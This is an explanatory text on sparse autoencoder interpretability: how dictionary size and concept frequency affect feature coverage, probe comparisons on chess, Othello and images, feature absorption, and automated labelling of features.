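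The researchers repeated the test on cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose single-word names with few other meanings, ranging from very common to very rare. This choice let them plot the chance of having a feature against frequency, but it also means that the overall share of these concepts with a feature would not measure the coverage of cities or animals in general.

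The result was an S-shaped curve, close to zero for rare concepts and close to one for common ones. The 50% point, slightly below one divided by the number of live features, came at roughly the same frequency in all four categories:

$$f_{50\%} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

| Dictionary | Live features | 1 / live features | Mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million features | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | about 970 |
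| 4 million features | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | about 370 |
| 34 million features | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | about 83 |

About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary are dead, which leaves about 12 million live ones. A concept mentioned once in every 12 million tokens, or about 83 times per billion, has a slightly better than even chance of having its own feature.

A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with a billion live features, or nearly 3 billion in total if the same proportion were dead. The training data would have to grow too. Suppose, for illustration, that a concept must appear 1,000 times in the training data for a dictionary to learn a feature for it. The once-in-a-billion concept would then require a trillion tokens.

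Despite this rule, scale has not solved the coverage of rare concepts, partly because many newer dictionaries are smaller. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes dictionaries for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, with between 32,000 and 128,000 features each. If every feature is live and the rule carries over, the largest would have an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 130,000 tokens. The 34-million-feature dictionary has the same chance of including a concept about 90 times rarer. The Qwen estimate is an extrapolation, since the rule comes from one model and one dictionary design.

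Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the model's training data or the dictionary's matters, because they trained their dictionaries on text similar to the model's training data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer some evidence that the dictionary's data matters. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For any two collections, between 26% and 59% of the features in one dictionary had a close match in the other. Features that were common in both collections were much more likely to have a match.

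But part of the mismatch also comes from the random starting point of training. When the researchers trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same data from different starting points, only about 55% of the features matched.

### Why common concepts come first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain the preference for common concepts as a problem of allocation. Suppose that activations are built from many separate properties, and that property *i* is present in a fraction *p*ᵢ of inputs. If the dictionary has no feature for a property, it pays a loss of 1 each time the property occurs. If it has one, it reconstructs the property perfectly and pays only the sparsity penalty λ. A feature for property *i* therefore reduces the average loss by

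$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

With λ = 0.2, a feature for a property present in 10% of inputs lowers the loss by 0.08, and a feature for one present in 0.1% lowers it by 0.0008. The best dictionary of *N* features therefore covers the *N* most common properties.

This could explain why the threshold is close to one over the number of live features. Under Zipf's law, which roughly describes how often words occur, the *n*th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*n*. The rarest property that a dictionary of *N* features covers would then have a frequency proportional to 1/*N*. Templeton and colleagues mention this connection as speculation. It fits measurements in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), where feature frequency in three dictionaries was roughly proportional to rank raised to a power between −1.00 and −1.20, though the rarest features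 were even rarer than this pattern predicts.

The simple theory can't be the whole explanation. It implies that every property above the threshold has a feature and every property below it has none, but the measured curve rises gradually.

Peng and colleagues proved a version for dictionaries that reconstruct activations only approximately, which they call the recovery principle. Let *T*(*m*) be the combined frequency of all the properties after the *m* most common. A well-trained dictionary of *m* features recovers every property that satisfies

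$$p_i \ge C \cdot T(m)$$

where *C* is a constant that does not depend on *m*. The proof requires the dictionary to use a suitable number of active features and assumes that no property always comes with another. (A separate theorem covers properties arranged in hierarchies, such as "dog" and "animal".) The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of rank, a dictionary of 10,000 features is certain to recover only on the order of 100 properties. In the researchers' simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger fraction.

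Other simulations went less well. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, so they had a complete list to check against. Each activation combined about 20 directions. The most common direction appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 316,000. They then trained dictionaries of four designs, each with exactly 3,200 features.

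TopK, the best design, recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the directions that the four designs recovered were among the most common. The frequency rule would have predicted a little over half if every feature were live. All four dictionaries still explained 71% of the variance in the activations, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the list.

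Even when all directions are equally common, coverage can depend on how researchers train a dictionary as much as on its size. In a test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 such directions, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another design, BatchTopK, recovered only three directions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports recovering nearly all of 4,096 equally common directions with a training method that sets target frequencies for groups of features.

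### When extra features add no new concepts

Larger dictionaries gain new concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that their two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. But some of the extra features represent things the smaller dictionary already covers. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) summarises work by Leask and colleagues that divides the added features into those that capture missing information and those that refine existing features.

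Michaud and colleagues studied how severe this problem could become. Their simple theory treats each property as present or absent, but some properties, called feature manifolds, take up several dimensions. For example, some language models appear to represent the days of the week as a circle.

To see how a dictionary represents such a shape, the researchers trained several on points spread around a circle. In larger dictionaries, each feature covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. A real dictionary might similarly use extra features to divide a common manifold more finely instead of covering a rare concept.

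Whether it does depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the *i*th most common property, and the loss on a manifold that has *n* features, fall as follows:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$$

A large α means that rare properties are very rare, so covering them saves little. A small β means that a manifold keeps benefiting from extra features for a long time. If α is smaller than β, the number of properties the dictionary finds grows in proportion to its size. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as

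$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger would find only about five times as many properties.

The researchers then simulated a case in which the most common property is a manifold and all the others are either present or absent, with α = 0.5 and β much smaller. A dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million distinct properties, and the other 97 million features went to the manifold.

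A rough calculation with β = 0.05 shows why. Savings are given relative to the frequency of the most common property. The 97-millionth feature on the manifold saves about 0.05 × (97 million)^−1.05, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A feature for the 3-millionth property saves (3 million)^−1.5, which is also about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Until the manifold has about 97 million features, adding another one there saves more than adding one for the 3-millionth property.

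Nobody trained a dictionary of that size. The simulation calculated the best allocation under these assumptions:

- Each feature serves only one property.
- Different properties lie in perpendicular parts of the activation space.
- Training finds the best allocation.
- Frequencies follow a power law, with α larger than β.
- At least one common manifold keeps benefiting from extra features.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries violate the first two, for instance through feature absorption. The last is also doubtful. They measured a β of about 0.05 when the artificial data formed a hollow sphere of six to eight dimensions, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 features. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a property could be more or less intense, the loss levelled off at about two features per dimension. They consider this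 case more realistic. At that rate, a circle for the days of the week would take about four features, which would hardly affect coverage.

The value of α is uncertain too. Michaud and colleagues ranked the features of two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a set that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, by how often each is active. Frequency fell as rank to the power −0.57 in one dictionary and −0.74 in the other. They take this to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but their formula has frequency falling as rank to the power −(1+α), which would make α negative. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* reports powers of −1.00 to −1.20, which by the same formula would put α between 0 and 0.2. These lower values make the bad outcome less likely, although the frequency of features may differ from the frequency of the underlying properties.

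Feature directions provide more direct evidence. If millions of features shared one manifold, many would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found few such features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined. They found more in a dictionary for the image model Inception v1, but those could be duplicates.

### Testing for expected concepts

Templeton and colleagues relied on a person to judge descriptions, but Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used labelled data in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. They reasoned that a good dictionary should contain certain features, such as ones for sentiment or for the language of a text, and assembled 61 datasets, each labelled yes or no for one such property.

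For each question, they fitted a separate logistic probe to every feature in the dictionary, using only that feature's value as input rather than the whole activation. They kept the probe with the lowest loss for each question and averaged these losses over the 61 questions. A perfect probe has a loss of 0. On a question with equally many yes and no answers, a probe that learns nothing has a loss of about 0.69.

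Larger dictionaries generally scored better on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Allowing more features to be active at once improved the score at first and then worsened it. On GPT-4, the score improved during dictionary training, even though that training used no labels. Dictionaries also scored better than a baseline that fitted the same probes to the individual numbers in the activation.

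That baseline is easier to beat than it looks. An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, while a dictionary can have more than 100,000 features, so the dictionary has many more chances to contain a good match. Larger dictionaries have the same advantage over smaller ones. The probes also read each feature's value before the TopK step sets most values to zero, so a feature could do well on texts where that step would set it to zero.

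The result is an average loss, so it doesn't show what share of the 61 concepts had a good feature. Gao and colleagues also warn that the test depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural. A dictionary could score poorly because its features don't match the categories used by the people who chose the questions.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Peng and colleagues checked much longer lists on their two embedding models, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The lists contained 242 one- and two-letter beginnings of English words, 93 continents and countries, and 499 groups of organisms, from kingdoms down to genera. For each category, they chose the feature and cutoff with the highest F1 on half of the data and then measured F1 on the other half, which removes matches that were flukes of the first half. They counted a category as recovered if this second score was above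 0.6.

The average F1 generally rose with dictionary size and was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 features, for both broad and narrow categories. Larger dictionaries therefore don't necessarily lose general concepts through splitting. In one dictionary of 512 features, the best feature for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of those beginning with "ab". At 2,048 features this fell to 24%, because narrower features were active on those words instead. At 131,072 features it was 95% again, even though the narrower features were still present. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest, so splitting may result largely from too tight a limit on active features.

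Wording also affected the count. When the input was just a city's name, no dictionary reliably detected the continent, so the researchers had to embed the question "what continent is [city] in" instead. A list of bare city names would have given continents very low coverage with the same model and dictionaries.

Results on images are mixed. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compared dictionaries with image models trained to recognise a chosen list of concepts. Coverage levelled off once the dictionaries reached a certain size, but allowing more active features raised it substantially. Frequency matters here too. Very few birds in Klotz and colleagues' collection have purple underparts, and none of the four photographs retrieved by their match for this attribute showed it.

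*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts how many of 159 reference classes have a matching feature, and includes a random baseline. The features come from AlphaEarth, a model that turns observations of the Earth's surface into vectors. Matches are scored by AUROC, the chance that a feature is more active on a random example of the class than on a random example of anything else. A feature that does not distinguish the class scores 0.5. A class counts as covered if at least one feature reaches 0.60 or is reliably less active on the class.

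| Dictionary of 1,024 features | Classes covered at 0.60 | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained (BatchTopK) | 140 (88%) | 116 (73%) |
| Trained, but with random fixed directions | 129 (81%) | 110 (69%) |
| Untrained | 120 (75%) | 88 (55%) |

Coverage of 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because an untrained dictionary reaches 75% under the same rule. The stricter threshold lowers both figures and widens the gap from 13 percentage points to 18. Dictionary size also inflates the count. Untrained dictionaries covered about 16 classes with 64 features and well over 100 with 1,024.

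At the lower threshold, individual numbers in the original AlphaEarth vectors covered 151 of the 159 classes. The trained dictionaries covered between 111 and 146, so each missed some classes that a single number in the original vector could detect.

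## Can a model represent a concept that has no feature of its own?

A model can represent a concept that has no feature of its own, at least in the sense that a probe can read the concept from the model's activations. One hint of this is that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs, while its largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. In smaller models, researchers can compare the two more directly by looking for a feature and training a probe for every concept on the same list.

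### Chess and Othello

Board games suit this comparison because the rules supply a list of concepts and a computer can label every position correctly. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models trained only on game records. One trained on 16 million chess games between people, and the other on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. (Othello players place discs on a 64-square board and turn a line of the opponent's discs to their own colour by trapping it.) Both models learned to predict the next move from the earlier ones, without being given the board positions.

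The researchers wrote three lists of properties that a position either has or lacks:

- **Chess pieces:** 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "there is a white knight on f3".
- **Othello discs:** 128 properties, one for each of the two colours on each square.
- **Chess strategy:** 140 properties chosen from knowledge of the game. Twelve are single properties, such as whether the player is in check. The rest record, for each square, whether the opponent threatens it and whether the player can legally move to it.

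They trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 features, on activations from the sixth of the model's eight layers. A feature *i* counts as on when its activation is above a fraction *t* of the highest value it ever reaches. If *φ*ᵢ is 1 when the feature is on and 0 otherwise, and *G* is the list of properties, the coverage score is

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(\varphi_i;\, g)$$

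Each property gets the F1 of its best single feature, and the score is the average of these F1 values. Like the MATCHScore, this average is not the share of listed properties that have a feature.

The second score, board reconstruction, uses all the features together. On 1,000 games, the researchers labelled each feature with every property that it indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. They then took 1,000 other games and predicted each position from the features that were on:

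$$P_g(\mathbf{x}) = 1 \ \text{ if at least one feature labelled } g \text{ is on, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The reconstruction score is the F1 between the predicted board and the true board, averaged over positions. For both scores, the researchers tried several values of *t* and kept the best result.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
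| Dictionary, untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first row is a random baseline, for which the researchers trained dictionaries on a model with the same design but random weights. The last row shows that the trained models' activations hold almost everything about where the pieces are. The best single feature for a chess property gives, on average, a much poorer indication. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.41 and 0.67 for chess coverage and reconstruction, without explaining the difference. These are even further below the probes.)

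The Othello gap is probably smaller than it looks. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) explains that the scoring software divides by 192 properties, including 64 for empty squares that it never scores. The highest possible coverage score is therefore 128/192, or 0.667. If the 0.52 came from the same calculation, the average over the 128 scored properties is 0.78, which is still well below 0.99.

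Both scores also depend on which pieces the list includes. Karvonen and colleagues left out chess pieces that were still on their starting squares, because the number of moves played is often enough to guess them. A dictionary trained on the model's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01 without these pieces and 0.52 with them.

### Why the whole board is easier to recover than one square

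Many chess features respond to a configuration of pieces. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a feature reliably indicates that both pieces are present, but it misses every position that has only one of them.

Suppose that 100 positions have a knight on f3, and that three features respond to them:

| Feature | Positions where it is on | Precision for the knight | Recall | F1 |
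|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight on f3 and pawn on e4 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Knight on f3 and pawn on d4 | another 40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Knight on f3 and king on g1 | the other 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The coverage score for this knight is 0.57. The reconstruction method predicts a knight whenever any of the three features is on, so it finds all 100 without a mistake. The first feature also helps locate pawns on e4. Sharing features in this way lets a limited dictionary describe a whole board without a separate feature for each piece on each square.

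The strategic properties are more varied. The probes and features in this table come from the trained chess model unless the heading says otherwise, and all the figures are F1 scores:

| Property | Probe | Best feature | Probe, untrained model | Best feature, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| The player can capture en passant | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
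| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Check has a perfect feature, and en passant, a rare pawn capture, has a nearly perfect one. "Can give check" is the clearest case of a concept that the model represents without a feature of its own. The probe does well on the trained model and badly on the untrained one, but the best feature scores only slightly higher than its random baseline. The baseline may be high because the concept is common. If the player can give check in 35% of positions, a feature that is always on has an F1 of 0.52.

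Forks (one piece attacking two others) and pins (a piece that can't move without exposing the king) are harder to judge because even the probes detect them poorly. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the model does not represent these properties linearly (along a single direction), and say more experiments are needed to tell whether it represents them at all.

### Dividing the feature's score by the probe's

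A low F1 for "fork" could be the fault of the dictionary or of the model. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, separate the two by comparing each feature with a probe for the same concept. Let *C* be the set of concepts for which the probe reaches an F1 above 0.6. Then:

$$\text{Normalised F1} = \frac{100}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\frac{F_1(\text{best feature for } c)}{F_1(\text{probe for } c)}$$

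If the best feature for "ceiling" scores 0.45 and the probe scores 0.90, the feature gets 50% of the probe's score. If the probe scores only 0.65, the same feature gets 69%. The chess model's best fork feature would get 56% (0.38 / 0.68), so its score is low partly because a linear method can't read forks well from the activations.

Mencattini and colleagues applied the measure to the image model DINOv2, using photographs from ADE20K in which people have labelled every pixel with one of 150 classes, such as sky or wall. DINOv2 divides each picture into a grid of 256 patches and computes an activation for each, so they could check whether a feature was active in the right part of the picture. With a TopK dictionary of 3,072 features, 16 of them active per patch, normalised F1 was 57.5%, which means that the best single feature reached, on average, a little over half of the probe's score, even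 for concepts that the model clearly represents.

Better reconstruction did not close this gap. When the researchers raised the number of active features per patch from 8 to 256, the variance explained by the TopK dictionary rose from 61% to 91%, but its normalised F1 fell from 58.0% to 48.0%. For a dictionary with the older ReLU design, normalised F1 fell from 51.5% to 27.8%.

They attribute part of the problem to a mismatch between the training method and the structure of pictures. A lawn or a ceiling covers many neighbouring patches, but an ordinary dictionary rebuilds each patch separately, so training does not discourage it from using different features for different parts of the same lawn. Their alternative uses the surrounding patches to estimate what a patch shares with its neighbours, and a second set of features to describe what is specific to that patch. This raised normalised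 F1 from 57.5% to 65.4% but lowered the variance explained from 70% to 52%.

Normalised F1 is more informative than F1 alone, but it is lenient in two ways. It leaves out concepts that the probe can't detect well, and it scores each class only on photographs that contain it. A "water" feature that also activates on every photograph of a desert would not score any lower for it.

### Concepts spread over groups of features

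Grammatical categories are a useful test in language models because linguists have already labelled large collections of text with them. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for 17 categories, such as noun, verb and determiner, in Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta. They used a dictionary of 131,072 features and about 250,000 labelled tokens.

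The study had three steps:

1. For each category, the researchers trained a probe on the features' values instead of on the original activations. A penalty pushed most of the probe's weights to zero.
2. They ranked the features with positive weights, and took them from the top until at least one was active on 95% of the category's tokens.
3. They pooled these groups and trained a classifier on the pooled features to choose among all 17 categories.

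The groups varied widely in size. Coordinating conjunctions such as "and" needed about 4 features, nouns needed 34, and adjectives needed about 80. The pooled set contained 498 features, 12% of which belonged to more than one category. A classifier that used only those 498 features was right about 87% of the time, compared with 88% for probes that could use the whole dictionary. When the researchers replaced all 498 with randomly chosen features, accuracy fell to 24%.

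However, these groups are also active on many words from other categories. The researchers wrote simple sentences, such as "I see the dog", and predicted a category whenever any feature in its group was active. Recall averaged 0.94, but false positives lowered precision to 0.19. The classifier avoids this problem by giving each feature a weight and comparing the totals. A rule that only checks whether any member is active, like the many-to-one matching of Klotz and colleagues, would therefore count most of these groups as poor matches for their categories, even though a weighted combination can identify those categories.

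A small group of features does not necessarily mean a neater concept. English has only a few coordinating conjunctions, so a separate feature for each word could cover the category without any feature for conjunctions in general. Bondielli and colleagues therefore interpret group size mainly as a measure of how many different words a category contains.

*AlignSAE* (2025) reports a wider spread, with an effective number of hundreds to thousands of features per concept in an ordinary dictionary. That measure includes every feature that tends to be active when the concept is present, even if the feature responds to something else in the same text. Further training with concept labels concentrated each concept in far fewer features, but researchers must know the concepts in advance, as with a probe.

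The number of features a concept is spread across also depends on the design of the dictionary. In experiments on photographs and restaurant reviews, Zhang and colleagues tried detecting concepts by requiring several features to be active at once. With a ReLU dictionary, combining five features raised the F1 for "tench", a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768, and 13 of the 15 concepts tested did best with more than one feature. When they also considered TopK dictionaries, 12 of the 15 scored highest with a single TopK feature. A concept that seems to lack its own feature may have one in another dictionary trained on the same model.

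### Absorption leaves holes in a feature

A concept may also have a feature that misses some examples because of absorption. For example, the female-names feature does not activate on "Lily", and a feature for "starts with S" might not activate on "short" because that word has its own feature.

The training penalty described earlier explains why this happens. Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **w** the direction for everything else about the word "short", and suppose that the two are perpendicular and have length 1. The model's activation on "short" is then **s** + **w**. A dictionary can rebuild it in two ways:

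| Features active on "short" | Reconstruction | Penalty, as a multiple of λ |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" (**s**) and "short" (**w**) | **s** + **w** | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| "Short" only, with direction **s** + **w** | **s** + **w** | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both arrangements give the same reconstruction, so training favours the one with the lower sparsity penalty. The model still represents the first letter of "short", and a probe trained on its activations can find it.

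The effect on a match depends on how common the absorbed words are. In a hypothetical sample, 200 tokens start with S and the general feature has no false activations. If "short" accounts for 20 of the tokens and is the only absorbed word, recall is 180/200, or 0.90, and F1 is 0.95. If separate features for ten common words absorb 120 of the tokens, recall falls to 0.40 and F1 to 0.57. "Starts with S" would fail an F1 threshold of 0.6, although the feature is correct every time it is active.

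Measures of reconstruction can't detect this. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, warn that a dictionary can score 0.99 on such measures while 5% of its features behave incorrectly, if the others compensate. They describe a more direct test, which is to find words where the expected first-letter feature is off and then check whether an unrelated feature carries the missing information.

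### What a successful probe shows

The comparisons above treat the probe as evidence of what the model represents. But the probe may have learned the concept from its own training labels, and the model may never use the information the probe finds.

A control task gives a probe meaningless labels to check how much it can learn from labels alone. Bondielli and colleagues assigned each word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and retrained the probe. A probe that only memorises words should do as well with these labels as with the real ones. The retrained probe's accuracy was 54%, compared with 88% with the real labels, so memorisation accounts for some of the result but not all.

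Another of their comparisons casts doubt on their conclusion that word identity plays a minor role. Probes trained on the model's input embeddings, which represent each word before the model has processed its context, also reached 88%, compared with 92% for probes on the activations from layer 30. The embeddings therefore already contain most of the information needed to guess a word's part of speech, so a score of 88% is not enough to show that later layers have formed a concept of "noun".

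Probing an untrained model is another control, and it gives much clearer results in chess. Probes for the positions of the pieces scored 0.98 on the trained model and 0.26 on the untrained one, so the labels alone can't explain their success. But each concept needs its own control. For "the player has a queen", a probe on the untrained model already scored 0.85, probably because players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on and the probe can estimate how many moves have passed.

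Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by intervening on the part of the activation that the probe reads and checking whether the model's output changes accordingly. Cao and colleagues cite several studies of Othello models in which editing the internal representation of the board changed the model's next move.

A model can have a nearly perfect readout of the board without treating identical boards as the same situation, so the readout does not show that the model uses the concept as a person would. Cao and colleagues also describe work by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello model trained on real championship games. When two different openings led to the same board, the model would predict a move after one opening but not after the other. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

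### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Whether single features are good enough depends on the task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether dictionaries could help detect harmful intent in requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B.

They expected dictionaries to have an advantage on unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only one or a few features has less room to do this. If those features match real concepts, the probe should also work on new kinds of request.

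The researchers trained the probes on about 4,000 requests. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, text added to get around a model's refusals. Other requests contained harmful text but had an innocent purpose, such as counting the words in it. The final test used 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent purposes that were absent from the training data.

| Probe | Training data | New kinds of request |
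|---|---|---|
| All the numbers in the activation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One feature | Could not fit the data | Much worse |
| About 20 features | Fitted the data | Distinctly worse |

Some of the difference came from the dictionary's training data, since further training on chat conversations closed about half of the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations also did significantly worse on the new requests than one trained on the original activations. The dictionary had therefore lost relevant information, which no choice of features could recover.

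Smith and colleagues give two possible explanations. The model may have a concept of harmful intent that the dictionary did not learn. Or the model may have no such concept, in which case the dictionary correctly has no feature for it and the probe succeeded by combining many other concepts. Probe-based coverage can be too high, and feature-based coverage too low, because a probe may combine any number of the model's concepts into one that a person has chosen.

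One task on one model is limited evidence, and the researchers say this result alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had reported similarly disappointing results. Bondielli and colleagues cite a study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on dictionary features did not consistently beat simple baselines across 113 classification tasks. Smith and colleagues decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but to keep them as a tool.

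### Looking for concepts nobody has listed

In these tests, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are less effective for acting on known concepts but valuable for discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction explains why some studies find them useful and others do not.

Smith and colleagues' experience partly supports this. While studying the features that their probes relied on, they found that the harmful and harmless requests differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether the text ended in brackets. They had not thought to train a probe for brackets. They removed these differences before the main comparison, which may have helped the ordinary probes, because those probes could otherwise have learned to rely on the differences. They find dictionaries most promising for investigating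 puzzling failures in models, and cite work by Marks and colleagues as an example. Karvonen and colleagues describe another study, in which Marks and colleagues showed that a person could change how a classifier behaves on new data by editing the features it depends on.

The Othello models provide a small test of whether dictionaries help when there are no labels. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves from how far the activation shifts between one move and the next. The method had an AUROC of about 0.68 on the original activations and about 0.75 on the features of the best of eight dictionaries, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves scored 0.94 in a separate test. Choosing the best of eight dictionaries makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be for a dictionary chosen in advance.

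A fair test of dictionaries as discovery tools would compare them with other ways of finding the unexpected. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the irrelevant differences in their data without a dictionary, given more time. They cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that simpler methods can find such differences about as well.

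## How are features labelled automatically, and how are the labels tested?

A dictionary can only help people discover something unexpected if someone works out what its features respond to. Nobody has time to study examples for millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model write a short description of each feature, called a label, and then have a language model test the label. This process is called automated labelling.

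### Writing a label

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used a standard version of the process on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Its dictionaries contain about two million features across 16 layers. The researchers picked out 540 that are active mainly in one of 15 languages. Each is active on more than 10% of the tokens in some collection of text in its language, so these are dense features and not a typical sample. The labelling had three steps:

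1. The researchers ran the model on text in all 15 languages and recorded where each feature was active.
2. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 the 40 examples with the strongest activations, each with 32 tokens of surrounding text, and asked it to describe the pattern.
3. They gave a language model the label and 100 test texts, and asked it to work out which ones activate the feature. The feature was active on 50 of them, spread evenly over ten levels of activation strength, and inactive on the other 50.

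They ran the third step twice, with two different tests. The whole job cost about $50, $5 for writing the labels and $45 for scoring them. Scoring costs more because each label takes one request to write but 200 judgements to test. At the same rate of about 9 cents per feature, labelling and scoring all two million features would cost roughly $190,000.

Labels should be tested on texts that were not used to write them, because a label can fit the examples it came from without fitting the feature in general. But *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that in the current version of delphi, a widely used open-source labelling program, 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature had also been given to the model that wrote the label.

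### Three tests of a label

Suppose a feature has the label "units of measurement", and one of the test texts is "She bought 10 kg of rice".

The oldest of the three tests is simulation, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for individual neurons. A language model reads the label and predicts how active the feature is on every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predictions *â*, over all the tokens *t* in the test texts:

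$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A bar over a symbol means the average. If the real activations on the six words are 0, 0, 4, 8, 0 and 0, and the model predicts 0, 0, 10, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.93. Predicting 5 instead of 10 for both words would give the same score, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

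Simulation is slow, since it needs a prediction for every token. According to Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, it also needs a fairly large model to give meaningful results. Newer tests ask for a yes or no:

| Test | What the model receives | What it must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a text | How active is the feature on each token? |
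| Detection | The label and a text | Is the feature active anywhere in this text? |
| Fuzzing | The label and a text with some tokens marked | Do the marked tokens fit the label? |

In fuzzing, the marks on an activating text show where the feature is active, such as on "10 kg", while the marks on a non-activating text are arbitrary. Fuzzing is therefore better than detection at checking whether a label describes the right part of a text. The label "shopping" might pass detection on the sentence about rice, but it should fail fuzzing because "10 kg" has little to do with shopping.

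Andrylie and colleagues used detection and fuzzing. The median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, where guessing would give 0.50.

### What a score of 0.70 can mean

One of the 540 features, number 5889 in the last layer, shows what lies behind such a score. In the detection test, the model recognised 64% of the activating texts (the true positive rate) and 76% of the non-activating ones (the true negative rate). With 50 texts of each kind, the counts are:

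| | Model answers "active" | Model answers "not active" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 activating texts | 32 | 18 |
| 50 non-activating texts | 12 | 38 |

The other scores follow from these counts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{32+38}{100} = 0.70 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{32}{32+12} \approx 0.727$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.727 \times 0.64}{0.727+0.64} \approx 0.681$$

The label is very vague, even though these scores look respectable. It describes "structural elements in formal or factual writing", and its examples include numbers, dates, conjunctions, prepositions, punctuation and proper nouns. Almost any sentence contains at least one of these. The feature also responds to informal speech, including a transcript of someone trying to remember a man's name. The label doesn't mention English, although the feature is active on nearly every English text in the study. Most of the 50 non-activating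 texts were therefore probably in other languages.

The F1 score especially overstates the label's quality here. A model that answered "active" every time would have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, for an F1 of 0.667, and the real label scored only slightly higher. Accuracy shows the difference more clearly, since answering "active" every time would score 0.50, compared with 0.70 for the label.

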